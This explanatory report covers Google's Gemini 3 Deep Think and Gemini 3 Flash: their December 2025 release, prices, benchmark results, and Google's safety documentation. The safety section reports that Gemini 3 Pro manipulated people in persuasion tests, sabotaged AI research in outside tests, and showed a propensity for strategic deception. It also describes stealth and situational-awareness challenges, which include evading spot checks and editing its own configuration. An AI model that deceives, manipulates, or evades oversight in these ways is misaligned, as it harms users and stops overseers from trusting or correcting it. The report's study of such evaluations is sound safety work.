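# Gemini 3 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Flash: their release in December 2025, capabilities and safety documentation

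## What were Gemini 3 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Flash, and who could use them at what price?

Gemini is a family of AI models that Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds for Google's chatbot and search engine and for outside developers. In December 2025 Google added two products to the family's third generation. It released Gemini 3 Deep Think on 4 December to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan. Gemini 3 Flash followed on 17 December and became the free default model in the Gemini app, Google's chatbot.

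Gemini 3 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Flash both build on Gemini 3 Pro, the large model that Google had released in preview on 18 November. Deep Think is a mode that users switch on to make Gemini 3 Pro spend more computation on an answer. Flash is a separate, faster and cheaper model that Google based on Pro, as the software directory AlternativeTo noted in *Google launches Gemini 3 Flash as the new default model* (2025). Safety tests of Gemini 3 Pro therefore apply more directly to Deep Think, which runs the tested model, though perhaps with more computation than during the test. They are only indirect evidence about Flash, because it is a different model.

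Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, usually along a single line, but Deep Think follows several lines at once. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Google's product director Tulsee Doshi (2025) wrote that it "uses advanced parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously". Abner Li, in *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra*, also quoted the phrase "iterative rounds of reasoning", which suggests that the system revisits its ideas before settling on an answer, and put the usual wait at a few minutes. In the launch announcements, Google did not say how many hypotheses the system pursues, how it chooses between them or combines them, or how many tokens (the units in which developers measure and price model use, each roughly a short word or part of one) a typical answer uses. Without those figures, an outsider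 cannot work out how much more computation Deep Think gets than an ordinary Gemini 3 Pro answer. In its launch post for Flash, *Gemini 3 Flash*, Google promised "Pro-grade reasoning" at lower cost but did not explain how it had made one model from the other.

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model, its limits and its safety results. The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is Google DeepMind's set of rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to deploy them; version 3 applied in December 2025. The framework defines critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An alert threshold is a test result below a CCL that indicates a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment.

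### Release and access

Google announced Gemini 3 Deep Think alongside Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. The announcement, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, called it an "enhanced reasoning mode" and promised it to Ultra subscribers within weeks, after further safety testing. They got access in the Gemini app on 4 December. It replaced Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which was also limited to Ultra subscribers, according to Android Central's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is Google's 'most advanced reasoning feature'*.

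Doshi told subscribers to select "Deep Think" in the prompt bar and Gemini 3 Pro in the model menu. According to Li, Deep Think was in the Tools menu and worked when the model menu was set to "Thinking". The two accounts agree, because "Thinking" was the app's label for Gemini 3 Pro until 17 December.

Doshi's post gave no price. Li put Ultra at $250 a month, and The Decoder gave the same figure for the standard plan. The subscription also included benefits such as video generation and higher limits on ordinary prompts.

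The December release of Deep Think probably allowed Ultra subscribers up to ten prompts a day, each with a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of 192,000 tokens. Techzine had reported both limits for the Gemini 2.5 version, and Google's help page listed the same ones in April 2026, when the mode ran on the successor model Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the December release had the same daily limit, a subscriber who used all 300 prompts in a month, and nothing else in the plan, paid about 83 cents for each.

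Gemini 3 Flash was available to far more people than Deep Think. On 17 December 2025, it replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the default model in the Gemini app, at no charge to users. The app had more than 650 million monthly users in November 2025, according to Pichai.

The app's menu changed on the same day. Google vice president Josh Woodward (2025), in *Gemini 3 Flash comes to the Gemini app*, described the new choices:

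- "Fast" used 3 Flash for quick answers.
- "Thinking" used 3 Flash for complex problems.
- "Pro" used Gemini 3 Pro, which Google still recommended for advanced mathematics and code.

The update therefore changed which model the "Thinking" label selected. Li's *Gemini app adds 3 Flash 'Fast' and 'Thinking' models, with 3 'Pro'* records that the menu had offered "Fast" and "Thinking with 3 Pro" since November. Choosing "Thinking" still selected Gemini 3 Pro on 16 December, but selected Flash after the update. The new labels could also mislead because Gemini 3 Pro reasons before it answers too, according to a press report reposted as aggregoctt's *Google releases Gemini 3 Flash, promising improved intelligence and efficiency*.

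The switch was more gradual in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. Google wrote on launch day that 3 Flash was "starting to roll out as the default model" there worldwide. At the same time, it opened Gemini 3 Pro to all AI Mode users in the United States as an alternative, with higher limits for paying subscribers.

Free use of Flash was also limited. According to Google's help page from April 2026, when 3 Flash still powered the app, everyone had general access to "Fast" but limited access to "Thinking". Subscribers to the three paid plans got 90, 300 or 1,500 "Thinking" prompts a day, while people without a plan got a "basic" allowance that could change often. Anyone who ran out could continue with "Fast" in the same chat. The context window also depended on the plan. The model could handle a million tokens, but free users got 32,000.

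Two days after the consumer launch, Google extended Flash to Workspace, its paid office and school accounts. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3 Flash for the Gemini app* (2025) lists business, enterprise, education, frontline and nonprofit editions in the rollout. Users in those organisations who already had the Gemini app received the model automatically, subject to their administrators' existing controls.

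At launch, Flash was the standard product for the public, but developers got it as a preview, which carries less assurance than a stable release. They could use it through the Gemini API (which lets outside software send requests to the model) and through Google's coding and cloud products. A reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* said that Google gives at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing a preview model, and recommended stable models for enterprise work.

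### What a request cost

Developers pay per token, and pay more for the text the model produces (output) than for the text they send (input). Google charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for 3 Flash, and $1 per million for audio input. The prices of the other two models in the table come from the report that aggregoctt reposted. The last column shows the price of a request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, or about 15 pages in and three pages out by Google's rule of thumb.

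| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | 0.8 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | 1.1 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with output doubled | $0.50 | $3.00 | 1.7 cents |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | 4.4 cents |

On Gemini 3 Flash, the input costs half a cent and the output six tenths of a cent, for a total of 1.1 cents. That is a quarter of the cost on Gemini 3 Pro and nearly 40% more than on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

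The third row doubles the output from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens because 3 Flash tends to write more than 2.5 Flash. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran 3 Flash through its Intelligence Index, a set of ten benchmarks. Its *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) reports that the model used about 160 million output tokens, more than double the count for 2.5 Flash and among the highest the company had measured. Most users would never see much of that text. Google Cloud lists "response and reasoning" together under the output price of the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a model that produces more reasoning costs more even if its visible answer is the same length. With 4,000 output tokens, the example costs 1.7 cents on 3 Flash, slightly over twice the 0.8 cents for 2,000 tokens on 2.5 Flash.

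The index run shows a similar gap. 3 Flash used 160 million output tokens, which come to $480 at list price. The older model used fewer than 80 million, which cost less than $200. Artificial Analysis nonetheless judged 3 Flash the cheapest model at its level of performance. It also described 3 Flash as "2x cheaper" than Gemini 3 Pro, although Flash's token prices are a quarter of Pro's. The smaller saving would make sense if Flash used about twice as many tokens as Pro on the same questions.

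Google advertised that 3 Flash used "30% fewer tokens" than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model of the previous generation, on typical traffic. It said in the same passage that 3 Flash adjusts how much it thinks and may think longer about complex tasks. Artificial Analysis compared 3 Flash with 2.5 Flash on hard test questions. If 2.5 Pro wrote 1,000 tokens on some request, 3 Flash 700 and 2.5 Flash 300, then 3 Flash would have used 30% fewer tokens than 2.5 Pro and more than twice as many as 2.5 Flash. Which comparison matters to a developer depends on the model they were using before. Someone who switched from 2.5 Flash and changed nothing else should have expected a bill that was larger overall and much larger for difficult work.

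### What replaced them in 2026

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the model underneath Deep Think, was the first to be retired. Google scheduled its API shutdown for 9 March 2026 and told developers to move to Gemini 3.1 Pro (Jessie, 2026, *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Is Being Deprecated*). Gemini 3.1 Pro cost the same, at $2 and $12 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 and $18 for longer ones. By April the Gemini app listed "Deep Think 3.1", still for Ultra subscribers only.

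On 17 May 2026 Google replaced fixed prompt counts for adults with a compute allowance that refreshed every five hours up to a weekly cap. Deep Think was among the features that used it up faster. Google also split Ultra into versions with five or twenty times the allowance of the cheaper AI Pro plan, and in June it offered Deep Think only on "eligible" Ultra plans. By November Ultra's entry price in the United States had dropped to $100 a month, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon is a new model for long and difficult reasoning. Ultra subscribers got it in the app on 10 November, and developers have paid $4 and $20 per million tokens for it since 1 December.

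Gemini 3 Flash stopped being the default on 19 May 2026, five months after it took over. On that day, at its I/O developer conference, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and made it the default in both the Gemini app and AI Mode worldwide, as it announced in *Gemini 3.5*. App users again paid nothing. Developers paid $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, three times the price of 3 Flash, so the example request went from 1.1 to 3.3 cents. In its own testing, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) found an even steeper rise. The new model cost $1,552 to run through the index, 5.5 times as much as 3 Flash and 75% more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Output was almost the same for the two Flash models, at 73 and 72 million tokens. The increase beyond the tripled price came mainly from input, because 3.5 Flash took more turns in tasks where a model works step by step with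 tools. (The index had evidently changed since December, when 3 Flash alone needed 160 million tokens.)

The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the app on 14 August, and 3.8 Flash came out in September. *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* (Mehta, 2026) reported that from 9 October people without a subscription would have only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter model. *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels* (Li, 2026) found that a single option, "Auto", had replaced the menu that let these users choose between Flash and Pro.

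On 12 November Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a fast model for everyday tasks and the nearest current equivalent of 3 Flash. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) that free users can get it, but that the app chooses whether to use it based on the prompt. It costs developers $1.50 and $7.50 per million tokens, or 3 cents for the example request.

Gemini 3 Flash remained available after it stopped being the default. As of September 2026, a reply on Google's developer forum still described it as a preview model with no shutdown date. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it had replaced in the app, stayed available to developers for almost another year. Since 1 December 2026, Google has redirected requests for the older model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Google's change log, reposted in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

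## What did Google claim the two could do, and what did outside tests find?

Google backed both launches with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. The score is usually the percentage of problems that a model solves. Five benchmarks matter most here:

- Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions that specialists wrote across many academic subjects.
- GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at about the level of a doctoral student.
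- MMMU-Pro tests reasoning about images, such as charts and diagrams, in college-level questions.
- SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problem reports from open-source software projects and checks whether its changes to the code fix them.
- ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The model must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few solved examples and apply it to a new grid.

Pichai published most of the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think on 18 November 2025, and Google published most of those for Flash on 17 December. Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 comes from its model card, as transcribed in *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (Kellogg, 2025). Flash's 33.6% comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard as it stood on 3 February 2026, which the independent researcher Johan Land (2026) copied in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*.

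| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 33.7% | 37.5% | 41.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.4% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | 81.2% | 81.0% | not given |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.0% | 76.2% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 33.6% | 31.1% | 45.1%, with code execution |

### Deep Think's scores

Deep Think scored only slightly higher than ordinary Gemini 3 Pro on the two tests of academic knowledge, by 3.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 1.9 on GPQA Diamond. Its large gain was on ARC-AGI-2, where the scores work out to about 54 of the 120 puzzles in the leaderboard's test set for Deep Think and about 37 for Gemini 3 Pro.

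These scores came from a preview version and were 16 days old when subscribers got Deep Think. On 4 December Doshi repeated the scores for Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2, called the mode "industry leading" on such tests, and gave no new results. Doshi also mentioned gold-medal performances at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the world finals of a university programming contest, but variants of the older Gemini 2.5 Deep Think achieved those.

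Outsiders had little chance to check Deep Think's scores, because until February 2026 Google offered the mode only in its app. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so a subscriber with ten prompts a day would have needed more than eight months to run it. The only source for the 41.0% is therefore Google. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which covers a later version of the mode, states that Gemini 3 Pro's score on this exam came from a leaderboard run by the company Scale AI, while Google calculated Deep Think's score itself. If Google did the same in November, the 3.5-point gain over Gemini 3 Pro compares an outside measurement with an in-house one.

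### What the ARC Prize Foundation verified

ARC-AGI-2 is the exception, because the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested the preview itself on unpublished puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model gets two attempts at each puzzle, and that at least two untrained people solved every one. The paper calls this set "semi-private" because the foundation has to send the puzzles through companies' APIs to test their models, which carries some risk of a leak.

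The scores of Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro are probably not directly comparable. Google marked both as "ARC Prize Verified", but only Deep Think's as "with code execution", meaning that the system could write and run small programs while it worked. This helps on these puzzles because a system can test a program on the solved examples before answering. The 14-point difference may therefore reflect both parallel reasoning and code execution. Separating the two effects would require running Gemini 3 Pro with code or Deep Think without it.

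Software built around a model can change this score a lot. The company Poetiq built a refinement harness, which is software that makes a model propose an answer, check it and revise it in a loop. According to Chollet and colleagues, the score rose from 31% to 54% when Poetiq applied the harness to ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, well above Deep Think's score.

Deep Think was also very expensive to run. Land's copy of the leaderboard lists it at $77.16 a puzzle, compared with $30.57 for Poetiq's system, $17 for human testers and $0.81 for Gemini 3 Pro without additions. Deep Think had no token price of its own, so ARC Prize used Gemini 3 Pro's prices and called the result provisional in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

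That choice makes the costs a rough gauge of computation. Deep Think used about 95 times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro, if the same prices apply to both. At $12 per million output tokens, $77.16 corresponds to about 6.4 million tokens for a single puzzle. The ratio can be far higher on easy puzzles. On one from the older ARC-AGI-1 set, Chollet and colleagues counted 96 reasoning tokens for Gemini 3 Pro and 138,000 for Deep Think.

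"Verified" was also a stronger word than ARC Prize's notes support. ARC Prize describes any result marked "preview" as unofficial and possibly based on incomplete testing, and says it will retest the model after release. It seems never to have done so. Two months after the release, the leaderboard still listed "Gemini 3 Deep Think (Preview)" with the same score and cost, and later in February ARC Prize verified an upgraded version instead. The version that subscribers used from December to February has no ARC-AGI-2 score of its own.

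Google's phrase "industry leading" was right about the raw score among commercial models, but Deep Think did not hold the official first place. In a review of the year published on its blog on 5 December, the day after Deep Think's release, ARC Prize (2025) named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the "top verified commercial model", with 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. (The foundation's technical report of January 2026 omits this ranking.) ARC Prize did not explain why it passed over Deep Think's 45.1%, but the most likely reason is that preview results are unofficial. Deep Think solved about nine more puzzles than Opus 4.5, at 35 times the cost. Poetiq's system beat both, although the foundation ranks such additions to existing models in a separate category.

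The lead did not last long. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and at its "X-High" setting it scored 52.9% at a cost of $1.90 a puzzle.

There is also some doubt about whether the 45.1% measures an "ability to solve novel challenges", as Pichai's announcement claimed. During the foundation's test, Deep Think's written reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The foundation had sent the puzzles as grids of digits and had mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but in ARC's drawings 3 is green and 6 is magenta. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had learned a good deal from ARC data, though they could not tell whether Google intended this or how much it raised the score. Deep Think had probably been trained on many similar puzzles, so the test puzzles were less novel to it than the benchmark's design assumes. The evidence does not show that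 it had seen the test puzzles themselves.

### Flash against Gemini 3 Pro

Flash came within a few points of Gemini 3 Pro on every test in the table and beat it on three. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3 Flash with Pro-level performance, rolling out now* lists two more tests on which Flash was ahead. Flash scored 49.4% on Toolathlon, which consists of long tasks in real software, and 57.4% on MCP Atlas, which tests multi-step tasks through a common standard for connecting models to outside tools.

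Most of Flash's wins were in writing code and using tools, while Gemini 3 Pro kept its lead on the two exams that demand specialist knowledge. Flash was also much cheaper on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.23 a puzzle. It scored higher and cost less on the easier ARC-AGI-1, at 84.7% and $0.17 a puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark.

Outside figures support most of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists Flash at 75% on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 3 Pro at 73%. On GPQA Diamond, it lists Flash at 89% and Pro at 93%. The two score 152 and 153 on Epoch AI's overall capability scale.

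Artificial Analysis, which had access to Flash before its release, gave it 71 points on the Intelligence Index, two below Gemini 3 Pro and 13 above Gemini 2.5 Flash. It measured 35% on Humanity's Last Exam, slightly more than Google had claimed. On MMMU-Pro, it placed Flash second to Gemini 3 Pro, whereas Google had put Flash ahead by 0.2 points, a margin so small that it makes sense to treat the two as tied. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) nevertheless describes Flash as "less capable" than Gemini 3 Pro, and the company's safety case for Flash relies on that judgement.

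Google advertised Gemini 3 Flash as three times faster than Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing measurements by Artificial Analysis. But Artificial Analysis also found it 22% slower than Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it replaced. Gemini 3 Flash produced 218 output tokens a second, which implies about 280 for the older model. Since it also wrote more than twice as many tokens on the index's questions, a full answer to a hard question would have taken at least two and a half times as long. It was still faster than rivals of similar ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for instance, produced 125 tokens a second at its "high" setting.

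### The 91% hallucination rate

Flash's weakest result was its 91% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, an Artificial Analysis test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. That rate was three points higher than those of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash also answered more questions correctly than any other model Artificial Analysis had tested, and it had the best overall score.

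Artificial Analysis defines this rate as how often a model "answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing", so it excludes questions the model got right. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a model that answers 500 correctly and has a 91% rate would give wrong answers to 455 of the other 500, or 45.5% of the whole test, and admit ignorance on 45. If it answered 900 correctly, the same rate would mean wrong answers to 91 of the remaining 100, or 9.1% of the whole test.

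A model with a lower rate can give more wrong answers. An older model with a rate of 88% that answered only 300 of the 1,000 questions correctly would give 616 wrong answers, compared with 455 for the first model.

The 91% does show that Flash almost never declined to answer on this test, so the fact that it gave an answer told a user very little about whether the answer was right. In the first example, the model gives 955 answers and 500 are right, so an answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

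The number spread widely in the days after the launch, and VICE's *Google’s Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explained that it did not mean nine in ten of Flash's answers were false. VICE also called Flash the most likely of all the tested models to invent an answer. Artificial Analysis did not claim that in its launch post, which compared Flash's rate only with those of two other Gemini models.

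### The same tests in 2026

Newer models soon overtook these scores. Google upgraded Deep Think in February 2026, and its *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that the new version scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam and a verified 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle cost $13.62, less than a fifth of the estimate for the preview. The new version gained little on images, scoring 81.5% on MMMU-Pro, only half a point above ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, according to a comparison in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering*.

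The ordinary successor model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.96 a puzzle, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. That is 32 points higher than the first Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about one eightieth of the cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro used roughly as many tokens as its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index, which suggests that the gain came from a better model rather than longer reasoning.

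By November 2026 the best models had nearly reached the maximum score on the benchmark. The later scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not list costs.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | November 2025 | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 33.6% | $0.23 |
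| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (upgraded) | February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 84.6% | not listed |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 94.2% | not listed |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 95.8% | not listed |

Gemini 3.7 Flash matched the upgraded Deep Think within six months. In November, the company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a model with downloadable weights, which scored 49.3%, more than Deep Think had a year earlier. The foundation introduced a harder successor, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It places a model in unfamiliar interactive games without telling it the goal, and GPT-6.2 has already scored 100% on it.

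Flash's scores left less room for improvement on other tests. The best scores Epoch AI reports for any model are 97% on GPQA Diamond and 83% on SWE-bench Verified, each eight points above Flash's score. On Epoch's overall scale, Flash ranked fourth of 152 models at release and is now tied for 61st of 242.

Google's next Flash model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was much more likely to admit ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer. In May 2026 Artificial Analysis measured its hallucination rate at 61%, 31 points lower than Gemini 3 Flash's. In the example with 500 correct answers out of 1,000, the other 500 responses would be 305 wrong answers and 195 admissions of ignorance. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also about 70% faster than Gemini 3 Flash, at more than 280 tokens a second.

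It scored 55 on the revised version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 46 for Gemini 3 Flash. The 71 that Gemini 3 Flash got in December was on an earlier version of the index, so it isn't comparable with these scores.

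## What safety evidence did Google publish for Deep Think?

Google published two sentences about safety tests of Gemini 3 Deep Think, both in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). One concerns content safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech or promotes suicide, and the other concerns the severe risks that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) covers. In both, Google wrote that tests in Deep Think mode "yielded results consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment". It gave no scores for the mode, and did not say which tests it ran or how much computation the mode used in them.

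Google's launch announcement of 18 November said that safety testers would get Deep Think before subscribers, who got it on 4 December. Neither the model card nor Google's longer safety report on Gemini 3 Pro names these testers or describes their findings, so it is unclear whether the two sentences are based on their work or only on Google's own tests.

Gemini 3 Deep Think has no model card of its own. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists one for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but not for the Gemini 3 version, and the company's frontier safety page lists a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

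Google seems to have added the two sentences after it first wrote the card. It briefly posted the card on 18 November, ahead of the launch, and a mirror of that early version contains neither sentence. The later version also includes the statement that Gemini 3 Pro "now features Deep Think mode", which suggests Google revised the card around the time of the mode's release or later. But Google's index still dates the card to 18 November, so the date of the change is unknown, and subscribers may not have been able to read the sentences on 4 December.

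"Consistent" could mean that the scores were nearly the same, or only that Google reached the same conclusions. For example, if Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 hacking challenges and Deep Think solved two, Google might still have judged both below the CCL and called the results consistent.

The content-safety results for Gemini 3 Pro itself were mixed but mostly good. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did 10.4 percentage points better on Google's automated test of text conversations and 3.1 points worse on prompts with images. Google's reviewers found that nearly all the apparent losses were false alarms or minor. Google DeepMind said the main remaining risks were jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and worse behaviour in long conversations.

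### What Google tested on Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) contains the original assessment of severe risks. Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the critical capability levels (CCLs) but reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

Outside groups also used their own methods to test a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, but Google did not name the groups in the report. In a post of 11 December, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who evaluate its models, but did not link them to the tests in the report.

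Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Its answers were generally accurate, but they added little to what is on the web and lacked the detail an attacker would need. The main benefit was saved time. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks also found that the model could save trained users time, but that it gave less trained users little help and sometimes made things worse for them. Other outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

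To measure hacking ability, Google DeepMind had Gemini 3 Pro try to break into simulated systems and retrieve hidden data. It solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in an older set, compared with six for Gemini 2.5 models, which put it over the alert threshold. It used unintended shortcuts on two of the 11, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved those properly too. A newer set has 13 challenges, each simulating a whole attack with several stages. The model completed none of them from start to finish, and Google took this as confirmation that it was below the CCL.

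The model had 75 attempts at each challenge and needed only one success. A model with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a challenge 78% of the time (1 − 0.98^75). The cyber test therefore already allowed ordinary Gemini 3 Pro a lot of computation per problem, which makes it less likely that Deep Think would have scored much higher.

Google also repeated questions in the CBRN multiple-choice tests, but it reported the average share of correct answers. The repetition therefore made the estimate more precise without giving the model more chances to succeed.

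The manipulation study had 610 participants, recruited online in the UK. One group talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured whether people changed their opinions, and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it stayed below the alert threshold. In separate simulated conversations, it used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without instructions to persuade anyone.

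Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro's machine learning research skills on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of engineering problems that take human experts several hours. It roughly doubled the scores of the 2.5 models on two tasks and scored about the same on the other three. Google judged its average score "substantially below" the alert threshold but did not publish the threshold. Outside testers found the model better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not reliably complete complex sabotage.

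The misalignment tests covered two abilities that a model would need to escape human control. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment. In one challenge, the model can finish its task only if it detects a limit on the length of its output and edits its own configuration file. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. One stealth challenge puts the model in a customer support job where it can close more tickets by breaking the rules, provided spot checks don't catch it. An earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11 situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges.

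Outside testers also found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour when the model worked as an agent. But they thought severe harm very unlikely, because Gemini 3 Pro was too weak at stealth and situational awareness.

That argument depends on the model's low scores, so the lack of separate scores for Deep Think is especially important here. If longer reasoning made the model better at noticing and avoiding oversight, the same tendency to deceive would be more dangerous.

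Google DeepMind also checked whether Gemini 3 Pro had distorted the tests. In some transcripts the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but Google found no case in which it had deliberately underperformed. Google reads a model's reasoning to look for harmful intentions, and an automated check rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts comprehensible. Google published no such figure for Deep Think, which produces far more reasoning.

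### How Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google published much more about the previous version of Deep Think. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 1 August 2025) runs to 20 pages and has separate results for each risk. Google said it ran full evaluations because the model had "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also disclosed that the tested version had a slightly different prompt and technical setup from the one users got.

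In the CBRN tests, eight internal and seven external experts examined what a poorly resourced attacker would need at each stage. They estimated that the model gave substantially more help than web searches with some stages. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold and could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Google released the model with additional safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of suspicious conversations and the option of disabling accounts. After further analysis, Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL.

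Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the CBRN alert threshold, but Google had changed the definition of the CBRN CCL in September. The old CCL applied to a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (FSF, 2025) instead applies the CCL to a model whose help to low- or medium-resourced actors in a set of reference scenarios would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

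Expected harm depends on how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. Suppose a model explains a difficult laboratory step much better than a web search does, but nearly all attackers would still fail at a later step. The model might count as providing significant assistance under the old definition while adding very little expected harm under the new one.

Google DeepMind described the new framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". That is a reasonable aim, and the new definition is broader in one way, because it includes attackers with medium resources. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on questions about gene cloning and showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting, so its better safety result does not mean that it had less knowledge of dangerous subjects. Google did not report whether the older model would have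 reached the alert threshold under version 3.

### The dispute over the February upgrade

Under version 3, Google must assess a new frontier model before or around its first release outside the company. Later versions need another assessment only if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Deep Think's 14-point gain on ARC-AGI-2 supports treating it as a material increase, though code execution may explain some of the gain. According to the model card, Google ran frontier safety tests in Deep Think mode, but the company did not say whether it thought the rule required them.

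The issue became public when Google released an upgraded Deep Think on 12 February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). Google DeepMind's evaluation document for the upgrade covered mathematics, programming and science but included no safety results. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, asked on social media whether he had missed the safety documentation. He said it would be "nuts" to have none after such a jump in capabilities, and warned that companies would have "really bad incentives" if only those that disclosed risks faced scrutiny.

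The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described Google's response in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. After correcting an initial statement, Google said that the upgrade did not trigger the FSF's requirements, but that it had run additional safety tests and would share them soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but called both the claim that they were optional and the delay in publishing them "unacceptable".

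Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing a larger problem. He argued that a model's abilities depend on how much computation it uses for each answer, and that anyone could already build software around Gemini 3 Pro that used more than Deep Think did. He therefore thought safety tests should measure what a model can do with, for example, $1,000 of computation and good supporting software. If companies did this from the start, he argued, releasing a mode like Deep Think would change little except to give casual users easier access to such methods. In the abstract of a later talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he proposed that evaluators plot performance against computation instead of reporting a single score.

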